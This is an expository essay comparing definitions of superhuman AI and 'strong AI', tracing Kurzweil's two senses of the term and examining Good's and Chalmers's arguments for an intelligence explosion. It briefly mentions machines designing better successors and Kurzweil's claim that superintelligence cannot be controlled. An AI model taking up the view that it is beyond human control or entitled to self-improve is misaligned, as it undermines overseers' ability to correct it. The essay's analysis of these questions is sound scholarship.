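Chen and colleagues did not require superhuman performance for general intelligence. People who use "strong AI" to mean intelligence beyond the human level do require it, but they don't all mean the same thing by "superhuman". In 1951 Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", as the AI researcher Yorick Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). Turing's "we" could mean the average adult, the best human specialists, or everybody working together. A machine could outdo the average adult at chemistry but know less than any chemist, or outdo every chemist but achieve less than a large laboratory.

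### How far beyond, and beyond whom

Let M(t) be how well a machine performs task t. "Beyond the human level" can then mean:

- better than the average person, M(t) > A(t), where A(t) is the average adult's performance;
- better than the best person, M(t) > B(t), where B(t) is the performance of whoever is best at that task;
- better than people working together, M(t) > C(t), where C(t) is the best that any well-organised group could do.

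A group can always give a task to its best member, so the group's performance, C(t), is never lower than the best member's, B(t). A definition can also require a wide margin over any of the three, and it must specify whether the machine has to outperform humans at every task, at most tasks, or only overall.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the oldest definition still in use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates this as a requirement that the machine's intelligence far surpass that of every human in every intellectual domain. The machine must therefore exceed B(t) by a wide margin at every task. Good compared the machine only with individuals, so an ultraintelligent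 machine might still design a worse aircraft than a company with 10,000 engineers.

Read literally, Good's definition is impossible to meet. Many people can play noughts and crosses perfectly and never lose, so no machine can far surpass them at that game. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, avoids the problem by grading performance separately in each domain. A machine is "strongly superhuman" in a domain if it beats all humans by a significant margin, and "optimal" if nothing could do better. Yudkowsky calls a machine superintelligent if it is one or the other in every cognitive domain.

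In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The word "practically" allows some exceptions. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, he wrote, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

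His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, worded the definition differently. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes it as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version doesn't mention the best brains or specify which humans it means. Wilks quotes another passage from the book, in which a superintelligence must "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This wording does specify the best minds, but "many" domains is a weaker requirement than "virtually all". A machine that was brilliant at science, engineering and strategy but poor at several other things could satisfy the second wording and fail the first.

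The philosopher David Chalmers set out a scale with three levels. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines them as follows:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers's "AI" has no upper limit. Every AI+ and AI++ is also an AI, so his lowest level is a clear case of the "at least" reading. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and that forecast would come true even if the first machine to qualify were vastly superhuman.

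AI+ is a lower threshold than Good's. Chalmers requires only that the machine be more intelligent overall than one very intelligent person, by any margin. Good requires it to be far better than the best person in each field, such as the best novelist at writing novels and the best geologist at geology.

The comparison with a mouse in the definition of AI++ raises a further difficulty, because it requires people to judge how far apart minds are in intelligence as well as rank them. Suppose that a mouse scores 1 on some test, the most intelligent human 100 and a machine 250. The machine qualifies as AI++ because it is 150 points above the human, who is 99 points above the mouse. On a logarithmic scale, the same scores become 0, 2 and about 2.4. The machine is then only about 0.4 above the human, who is 2 above the mouse, so it no longer qualifies, though its abilities are the same. Chalmers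 recognises that the choice of measure matters and asks for one that fits ordinary intuitions about intelligence, but few people have firm intuitions about how many times more intelligent a human is than a mouse.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, has since set a much higher threshold. It reserves "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts worked on a single problem for ten years, an ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less.

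| Term | Which humans it must beat | Where | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | The best person at each task | Every intellectual activity | Far |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| Chalmers's AI | The average human (a tie is enough) | Intelligence overall | No margin |
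| Chalmers's AI+ | The most intelligent human | Intelligence overall | Any margin |
| Chalmers's AI++ | The most intelligent human | Intelligence overall | At least that person's lead over a mouse |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Large groups of experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably, and about ten times faster |

A machine that equalled the best human specialist in every field, but surpassed none of them, would meet some of these definitions and not others. It would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, but it would presumably count as AI+, because it would be more capable overall than any one person. Genewein and colleagues place such a machine between their AGI and their ASI, but grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

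Definitions also have to specify what tools the humans may use. People with computers and textbooks can do more than people without them, so the human level rises as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They rule this out by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. Chalmers sets the standard at present-day humans and counts people with brain implants as artificial systems, so a sufficiently enhanced person could be an AI+.

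Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI only if it performs about as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They decided against this definition, partly because it might set the threshold much higher still.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His standard example is an upload, a detailed computer copy of a person's brain. An upload running a million times faster than the original brain would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds.

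Bostrom and Chalmers disagree about whether speed alone can take a mind beyond the human level. Bostrom's 1998 paper calls an upload on a fast computer "weakly superintelligent". Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a very fast copy of an average person would be an AI but not an AI+. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's opening definition in 1998 seems to exclude the upload as well, since an average mind does not become "much smarter than the best human brains" by running faster.

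Whether a fast upload of an average person would outperform an expert depends largely on whether the task has a deadline. If each had an hour to plan the defence of a city, the upload would have over a century of thinking time and would probably beat any general. With no time limit, the general might win, because an average person can't solve some problems however long they think.

Wilks objects that very fast calculators have existed for decades without anyone considering them intelligent. This is true, but unlike a calculator, Bostrom's speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do. Wilks is more persuasive when he doubts that a superfast teacher or diplomat would be very successful, because the pupils and the other diplomats would still think at the usual speed.

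A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Suppose a company trains one AI to be a competent chemist and then runs 100,000 copies of it. Genewein and colleagues note that a copy can include everything the original has learned, so the company would not have to train the other 99,999. The copies could test 100,000 compounds in the time one chemist needs to test one. They would help much less with a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

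In 1998, Bostrom had excluded companies from superintelligence because they were not intellects. Collective superintelligence can consist of many intellects, but it must outperform everything that exists now, which rules out today's companies. Genewein and colleagues similarly allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies, but they compare it with large groups of people. That seems fairer than comparing it with one person, since almost any human-level AI would then count as superintelligent once it was cheap enough to copy a million times.

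The remaining form is quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human's and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It is usually illustrated by comparing people with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee cannot draft a contract, and it still couldn't if it thought faster or worked with a thousand others. Quality superintelligence does not require fast hardware, either. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes restricting an AI's memory and processing speed to keep it at or below the human level, but warns that such a machine could think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality.

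It is hard to give an example of something only a quality superintelligence could do. Wilks complains that Bostrom's examples, which include predicting how peptides fold and sending self-copying probes to other planets, come from specialised fields in which few readers can tell whether the task needs a superintelligence. The folding example has since supported his complaint, because AlphaFold, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, has become superhuman at a closely related problem.

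Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks finds this odd, because faster processors alone have not improved the quality of AI. But Bostrom's claim was about research, and a fast enough mind could do centuries of work on designing better minds. Whether that work would succeed is part of the argument about how human-level machines might become superhuman.

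### Why a chess program does not qualify

Every definition in the table requires breadth. As Wilks notes, Bostrom had to mention many domains because computers had long outperformed people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. A program that only proves theorems does not qualify either, no matter how deep the theorems are.

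*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the term "savants" for systems that greatly exceed human performance in only one or a few domains, from pocket calculators to protein-folding predictors. Some writers call them "narrow superintelligences", but the paper rejects that term as a corruption of Good's and Bostrom's definitions. The term also makes it easy to think of a calculator as a small step towards general superintelligence.

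Good was also unimpressed by victories at chess because a machine could sometimes beat a grandmaster just by storing a trap in the opening moves, which he wrote would be "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. Shuffling tests whether the machine can play chess or has only memorised the answers, much as later researchers tried to do with ARC-AGI-2, but a machine that passes the test is no less narrow.

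Today's leading models have too many strengths to be savants but too many weaknesses to be superintelligences. Genewein and colleagues describe them as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI. Their account of what AI had done by 2026 includes a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also includes the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

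### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Some critics think the phrase "beyond human intelligence" makes no sense. In a 1976 book, Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, attacked the idea of measuring intelligence on one scale. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he concluded that its intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs, because it would learn from a life very different from a person's.

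The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) makes the objection more bluntly in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He complains that technical people picture intelligence as a line on a graph, as Bostrom's book does, with small animals at the low end. In the version of the essay on his website, The Technium, Kelly writes that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

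François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, also treats intelligence as having more than one aspect, but he draws a different conclusion. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet says that engineers might build systems that generalise better than people do, or that apply to a broader range of problems. A machine could improve in one of these ways without the other, yet Chollet says that such systems would have "intelligence beyond that of humans".

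A single scale of intelligence works fairly well for people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor called g. Chalmers mentions g to support the idea that intelligence is measurable, but warns that the correlations may not hold in machines. For example, a person who can prove hard theorems can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph, but nobody can assume the same of a machine.

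*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, finds Kelly's argument unconvincing. One reply is that a person who is both taller and heavier than another is bigger, even though nobody can add centimetres to kilograms. In the same way, a machine that does at least as well as the best human at every relevant task, and better at many of them, is beyond human intelligence, whatever the units. Mathematicians call this dominance. Good's definition works this way, and so does Yudkowsky's, which grades each domain separately without adding the grades together.

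The reply shows that "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning, which refutes Kelly's claim that it has none. But this meaning applies only to machines that never lose to people at any relevant task. If a machine beats people at 999 tasks and loses at one, neither dominates the other. The comparison also depends on which tasks are relevant, since a machine that dominates people would no longer do so if a single task at which it loses were added.

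The Legg-Hutter score avoids having to choose tasks by summing over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate. Its formula is Υ(M) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(M, μ), where V(M, μ) is machine M's expected reward on the task and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler tasks count for more, with each ten extra bits of program length dividing a task's weight by 1,024.

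The score puts all possible machines on one scale, which answers the complaint that no such scale exists, but it may not be the scale people have in mind. The formula gives no extra weight to medicine or friendship. There is also no general method for calculating K. Genewein and colleagues use the score only as an informal guide. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit it to tasks of present and future human interest, though someone would have to decide which tasks those are. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal measures like this one as examples of presenting a choice of values as a purely technical matter.

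### A machine that wins at 17 tasks out of 20

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* illustrates superintelligence with a diagram of an imaginary system that exceeds human performance in 17 of 20 domains. Such a system could beat every human by a wide margin in those 17 and do worse than most people in the other three.

Good's and Yudkowsky's definitions exclude the machine because it does not surpass people at everything. Under Chalmers's definition, it could be an AI+ if some overall measure ranks it above the most intelligent human. Under Bostrom's 2014 wording, its classification depends on whether 17 out of 20 is "virtually all" and whether the missing three are "domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses Bostrom's wording and counts the machine as a superintelligence.

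Counting domains is a weak test because nobody knows where one domain ends and the next begins. If the machine succeeds in 17 of 20 domains, including mathematics, its share is 85%. Splitting mathematics into ten branches raises that share to 90% (26 of 29), while splitting one of the three failures into ten lowers it to 59% (17 of 29).

It matters much more which three domains the machine fails in. If they are bridge, crosswords and wine tasting, almost everyone would readily call it superintelligent. If they are learning an unfamiliar job, keeping track of a project for months and understanding what other people want, it would need human supervisors for most of its work. Failures at such ordinary tasks are quite likely. Wilks recalls that the AI pioneer Seymour Papert spoke of a "superhuman-human fallacy", because he thought the interesting and demanding problems were those of normal human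 activity.

Kelly is mostly right about this machine. There is no fact about whether it is smarter than people beyond what it does better and what it does worse. The dominance reply doesn't help, because the machine is worse than people at some things. But it would still matter that the machine was better at chemistry and programming than anyone alive. Chalmers makes a similar point when he restates his argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. He writes that people care about superhuman machines because of particular capacities, such as doing science, creating weapons or bringing about world peace, and that each of these can be compared separately.

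### Who uses "strong AI" for superhuman machines

Writers who define superhuman intelligence carefully have rarely called it "strong AI". Good wrote 15 years before Searle introduced the phrase. Chalmers uses it once in the first half of his paper, in a footnote that refers readers to his earlier replies to Searle and other critics, which suggests he means the claim that machines can have minds. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s do not show "that strong AI is dead and that superintelligent machines will never be built", but it is unclear whether he meant the same thing by the two phrases. In the same paper, he uses "strong superintelligence" for an intellect that is both faster and better than a human's.

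The use of "strong AI" to mean intelligence beyond the human level is more common in popular writing. Shortform's *Ray Kurzweil*, an article from a publisher of book summaries, says that software engineers now divide AI into three levels. In this division, narrow AI performs specific tasks, general AI can learn and understand as a human mind does, and strong or "super" AI exceeds the human mind and thinks in ways people can't imagine. The article doesn't name any engineers who use this division, and it adds that some computer scientists consider general and strong AI essentially the same.

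The three steps conflict with IBM's explainer, which treats strong AI as another name for AGI and puts superintelligence above it. A conscious machine exactly as capable as a person would be strong AI under IBM's definition but not under Shortform's. The three steps still have an obvious appeal, since "strong" sounds like more than "general".

The Shortform article applies its own division inconsistently. Elsewhere, it describes strong AI as the state in which computers "reproduce and exceed every aspect of human intelligence", including conscious thought. A few paragraphs later, it reports Kurzweil's prediction that "human-level strong AI" will arrive around 2029.

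## Ray Kurzweil's two definitions in 2005

The inconsistency in the Shortform article goes back to Kurzweil, who gave two definitions of "strong AI". In *Long Live AI* (2005), an August essay in Forbes, he described it as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". In his book *The Singularity Is Near*, due out that September, he defined it as "artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence".

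A machine that beats people at everything meets both definitions, because it has the full range of human intelligence and more, but one that only equals people at everything meets just the Forbes definition.

### The Forbes essay

Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005) quotes the part of the essay in which Kurzweil contrasts strong AI with narrow AI. Kurzweil defined narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", such as diagnosing heart disease or landing an aeroplane.

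"Full range" sets no upper limit on skill, but Kurzweil's estimate of the necessary hardware suggests that he had the human level in mind. He thought 10 quadrillion calculations a second would reproduce the functions of every region of a human brain. That was a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer could do at the time, and he expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by about 2020.

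### How the meaning shifts in the book

Chapter 5 of *The Singularity Is Near* describes revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil considered robotics the most profound of the three because he used the word to mean machine intelligence greater than that of unenhanced humans. He thought such an intelligence would not need a robot body at first, since it could build one for itself or affect the world in other ways. He wrote that the real issue was strong AI, and he defined the term in brackets.

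In the next paragraph he writes that "artificial intelligence at human levels will necessarily greatly exceed human intelligence". This is a contradiction if "human levels" means approximately as intelligent as people. It makes sense if he expects a machine's skills to develop unevenly, as Grace does. He gives several reasons:

- Machines can copy what they have learned. Kurzweil's company trained one set of research computers to recognise speech, and hundreds of thousands of customers then simply loaded the results. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language.
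- Machines remember billions of facts exactly, and they will be able to read everything that people put on the web.
- Machines can combine their processors and memory far more easily than people can combine their brains.
- Evolution made people good at recognising faces and speech but not at finding patterns in financial data. Machines can apply the same methods to any kind of pattern.
- Machines can always perform at their best, and one machine can combine skills that no one person has time to master, such as composing music and designing transistors.

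While giving the last of these reasons, Kurzweil asks whether a human level of composing means Beethoven's level or the average person's. He answers that machines will match and then exceed the best human in each area. His reasons support only part of this. Copying would let a machine with Beethoven's skill pass it on to a million others, but it doesn't explain how the first machine would acquire that skill. As AI Impacts notes in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, machines can have some advantages over people without an overall advantage.

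Kurzweil then asks whether strong AI or advanced nanotechnology will come first. He writes that strong AI could lead to nanotechnology because "strong AI would imply superhuman AI for the reasons just cited", and superhuman AI could solve the remaining design problems. The quoted claim needs reasons only if "strong AI" now means AI at the human level, since AI that exceeds human intelligence by definition is already superhuman. He predicts strong AI around 2029, a few years after full nanotechnology.

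In the next paragraph, Kurzweil again uses "strong AI" to mean superintelligence. He writes that it will have far more profound consequences than nanotechnology, because people can at least try to manage nanotechnology, while "superintelligence innately cannot be controlled". Later in the chapter he returns to the human-level sense. He describes a cartoon of a man surrounded by signs naming tasks that only people can do. The hardest of the remaining tasks are reviewing a film, holding a press conference and translating speech. Once machines can do those, he writes, "the era of strong AI will have started".

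### A hundred people from a shopping mall

Kurzweil also discusses the argument that strong AI would immediately lead to runaway improvement, with each machine designing a better one in less time than the last. He accepts the logic but disputes the timing, and he replaces "strong AI" with the more exact phrase "human levels in a machine." He writes, "Achieving human levels in a machine will not immediately cause a runaway phenomenon." He notes that there are already billions of examples of human-level intelligence and that they have limitations.

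Kurzweil imagines asking a hundred reasonably well-educated people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. They would not get very far, even with a template of human intelligence to work from, and would probably struggle to build a simple computer. Making them think faster and remember more would not immediately help. But a hundred scientists and engineers with the right training could improve a design that they were able to study and change. If a machine became equivalent to a hundred such experts, then a thousand, then a million, all working much faster than people, intelligence would eventually rise rapidly.

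The example separates being as intelligent as a person from being able to build something more intelligent. It also shows the limits of two advantages on Kurzweil's list, speed and memory. He gives the crowd both, but it still makes little progress because it lacks expertise. A crowd with perfect memory and plenty of time could presumably study engineering. Kurzweil says only that the extra speed and memory would not solve the problem immediately, and he expects machines to spend the years after 2029 acquiring the skills and knowledge they lack.

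Kurzweil connected the difference to two tests. He considered passing the Turing test comparable to matching an average educated human, so a machine that passes is closer to the people in the mall. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a harder version, in which a member of the US National Academy questions a computer and an elite scientist from the member's own field and tries to tell them apart. Other members repeat this in two more fields. Kurzweil thought a machine able to pass Feigenbaum's test could improve its own design. He expected machines to pass it in some fields at about the same time as the Turing test, but to pass it in every field only later, which is why he called the 2030s a period of consolidation.

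| Kurzweil's timetable | What machines can do | Strong AI as defined in Forbes? | Strong AI as defined in the book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2029 | Pass the Turing test | Yes | Only if better speed and memory are enough |
| The 2030s | Match experts in one field after another and improve their own designs | Yes | Yes, once they surpass people overall |
| Mid-2040s | Multiply human intelligence by billions | Yes | Yes |

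### Where the two dates come from

Kurzweil defined the Turing test much more carefully than "strong AI". In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the test by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. They spent months negotiating the rules, including what would count as a "machine" and a "human". Kurzweil considers their version of the test much harder than others, so the 2025 experiment in which judges usually took GPT-4.5 for a person does not settle the bet.

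According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil instead based the later date on how much computing capacity the world would add each year. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. At that price, spending $10¹² a year on computing would add 10²⁶ calculations a second, roughly his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much, so the same annual spending would add a billion times the capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil placed the Singularity, his name for this transformation, at the later date because he thought the expansion in the early 2030s would not be profound enough. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why adding the equivalent of every human brain each year would not already be disruptive.

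The point about the people in the shopping mall therefore explains why there should be a delay after 2029, but the length of that delay comes from this hardware forecast. A billionfold improvement takes about 30 doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the computing power a dollar buys would have to double about every six months. In the 2005 book's sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says it doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, 30 doublings would take 40 years. In 2005 he had expected the doublings to keep getting faster. The sequel keeps the date of 2045 but forecasts that people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by then, whereas the earlier book spoke of billions.

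### Equivocation or shorthand

On a harsher reading of the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil uses "strong AI" in two senses so that support for one claim seems to support another. The best evidence is the passage where he dates strong AI to 2029 and then warns that nobody can control superintelligence. A reader could easily conclude that uncontrollable machines will arrive in 2029. But his argument for 2029 is about a machine that can converse like an average educated person, and his shopping-mall example implies that such a machine could not yet set off runaway growth in intelligence.

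On the more charitable reading, Kurzweil uses one term for both stages because he thinks human-level machines inevitably become superhuman. The text mostly supports this reading. He argues for the step from strong AI to superhuman AI instead of relying on his definition, and he openly discusses the delay between the Turing test and the Singularity. He already held this view in 1991, when he said in an interview that TechRadar revisited 35 years later that a machine equal to people in some areas is "necessarily going to be greatly superior to human intelligence in other areas".

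The charitable reading is probably right, but it doesn't make the two definitions interchangeable. Even if human-level machines always became superhuman, they would be human-level first, so the two stages would have different dates. Kurzweil put about 15 years between the Turing test and the Singularity. Using one name for both stages also makes a disputed prediction part of the definition. Someone who expects human-level machines but doubts that they would improve themselves very far can't say so using "strong AI" as the book defines it.

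His 1991 remark was also more careful than the 2005 version. In 1991 he predicted that machines' abilities would be uneven, and current models largely fit that prediction. In the book he drops "in other areas" and makes the much larger claim that the machine will greatly exceed human intelligence as a whole.

### What McDermott and Goertzel took him to mean

The computer scientist Drew McDermott responded to the book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, replied to both Kurzweil and McDermott in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). According to Proulx's (2007) summary of Goertzel's paper, Goertzel addressed McDermott's objections that Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was near, that scanning a brain into a computer would not explain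 human intelligence, and that machines could not realistically keep increasing their abilities without limit.

McDermott evidently took Kurzweil to be predicting far more than human-level AI, since the complaint about unlimited growth would not apply to a machine that only equals people. The objection about scanning is also more damaging to the later stage. A working copy of a brain could be as intelligent as the original, and so count as strong AI by the Forbes definition, even if nobody understood how it worked. But Kurzweil's case for going beyond human intelligence depends on understanding how intelligence works. He compares intelligence to flight, where engineers understood the principle that gives a wing its lift and then built all of aviation on it. Without that understanding, engineers could run the copied brain faster or make more copies, but they would have no principle to build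 on.

Goertzel, in Proulx's summary, took Kurzweil's strong AI to be AI that "matches or exceeds human intelligence". This combines the two definitions into the "at least" reading, which is a reasonable way to reconcile them because a machine that fits either definition also fits this one. But, as with Chalmers's lowest level, a reader given a date for such AI cannot tell which of the two to expect.

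Goertzel preferred the term "artificial general intelligence". He thought "strong AI" could be confused with Searle's thesis, and that "human-level AI" was hard to define and implied that human minds were the right standard. He considered the Singularity a serious hypothesis but did not treat it as inevitable. He found steady, incremental progress and dead ends plausible as well as a "Kurzweil scenario", and he wanted Kurzweil to attach confidence intervals to his dates. He thought AGI might be achievable within his readers' lifetimes.

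### Kurzweil's terms in 2024

In the introduction and opening chapter of *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes of "general intelligence" and "superhuman AI" rather than "strong AI". He tells readers they are probably closer to the first superhuman AI than to his 2012 book, which for someone reading in 2024 means before about 2036. These terms are clearer, but the publisher still conflates the two stages on the book's jacket. There the publisher promises that AI will "exceed human levels of intelligence" by the end of the decade, while the author note says Kurzweil predicted that computers would "reach human-level intelligence" by 2029.

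Kurzweil kept 2029 as the date for the Turing test but changed his account of what passing it would mean. In 2005 he had compared a machine that passed to an average educated person. In 2024 he writes that such machines will have abilities that "go far beyond the best humans in most fields". They will have to hide these abilities to pass, because a program that instantly solved any mathematical problem would reveal that it was a machine. This new account leaves little of the contrast with the people in the mall.

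He had also raised his standard for "human-level". Corbin (2024) interviewed him for The Guardian that June in *AI scientist Ray Kurzweil*, and ZME Science quotes his answer that human-level intelligence generally means "the ability of the most skilled humans in a particular domain". He expected AI to reach it in most respects by 2029, with perhaps a few more years for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. He defined AGI as doing everything that any human can do, "but to a superior level", and expected it at the same time. But in an interview about the new book on the American radio programme Science Friday, he described AGI as the point where a computer "can do anything a human can do", and did not mention doing it better.

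## Arguments that human-level AI would become superhuman

Kurzweil used "strong AI" for both human-level and superhuman AI, two stages he expected about 15 years apart. The longer the actual gap, the more this ambiguity matters. Suppose a forecaster predicts strong AI for 2035 without saying whether it will equal people or exceed them. If human-level machines become superhuman within a week, readers can ignore the ambiguity. If the step takes 40 years, a reader who picks the wrong sense will be off by 40 years. If nobody ever manages the step, the forecast could come true only in the human-level sense.

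Researchers call the speed of this step "takeoff speed". Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives the classic definition, the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, but calls both terms "very slippery". Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, prefers to ask about effects. If AI became able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make in each calendar year? This question doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, but the answer depends on laboratories and factories as well as on how capable the AI is.

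### Good's argument of 1965

Most later arguments start from a short passage by Good. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

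Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation of the passage omits this condition, which Gizmodo includes.

Few people would deny that designing machines is an intellectual activity. The claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines" is less straightforward, because an explosion requires machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, not just better than anything people could build. Chalmers supplies the missing step: if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, the best machine people can design is at least as good as that one. If the ultraintelligent machine can improve on the best human design, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.

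This reasoning works only once. A machine designs the next model, so that model might be better than human designers but still be unable to design a better model than itself. Good also compared his machine only with individuals, whereas companies with thousands of employees build today's AI models. A machine that outdid any individual might not outdo a whole company until its owners ran enough copies of it.

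The main limitation of Good's argument for the meaning of "strong AI" is that it starts with a machine already far beyond the human level, so it does not show that a machine equal to a person would lead to anything better. A machine that designs AI only as well as an average adult would not improve on the best existing designs, as Kurzweil's example of a crowd in a shopping mall illustrates. Good also thought that people would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, so he left the early progress toward his machine to human researchers.

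### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's argument includes the step that Good skipped:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers defines AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, AI+ as intelligence exceeding that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ as superintelligence. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps, but chose the more cautious figure. His argument could therefore be sound even if human-level and superhuman machines arrived 30 years apart.

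Each premise also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban on AI research, or a lack of interest could each be a defeater. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the argument would then be almost empty. For example, if nobody could build a machine better than a human, that would show the argument to be wrong and would not count as a defeater.

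After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. His account was published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. The published paper does define the terms, but its definition of AI has no upper limit, so the first AI might also be the first AI+. The second premise would then come true at once, without a human-level stage.

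Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Searle would object that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument doesn't depend on who is right, because here he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour.

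The step from human-level to superhuman AI depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because parents can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more promising, because engineers can usually find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm. Today's AI comes from machine learning, and its developers have kept improving it.

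Chalmers finds neither of two possible objections very plausible. One is that human beings are already about as intelligent as anything can be, which would mean that evolution happened to stop close to the upper limit. The other is that people's ability to build intelligence runs out exactly at their own level.

Chalmers uses a more careful version of Good's argument to get from AI+ to AI++. If every machine can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed proportion, enough generations will lead to AI++. This requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time,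 from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above where they started.

Diminishing returns of this kind would not stop machines from passing the human level. A machine 21% more intelligent than the most intelligent person would still be strong AI in the sense of exceeding human intelligence, if any margin is enough. It would fall far short of superintelligence, so the objection weakens Good's conclusion more than it weakens the claim that slightly better machines will surpass human-level ones.

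Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection based on the structure of intelligence. He replies that small differences between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person given the same task would have produced nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing also had help from colleagues and earlier mathematics, so not all of the difference was due to his brain.

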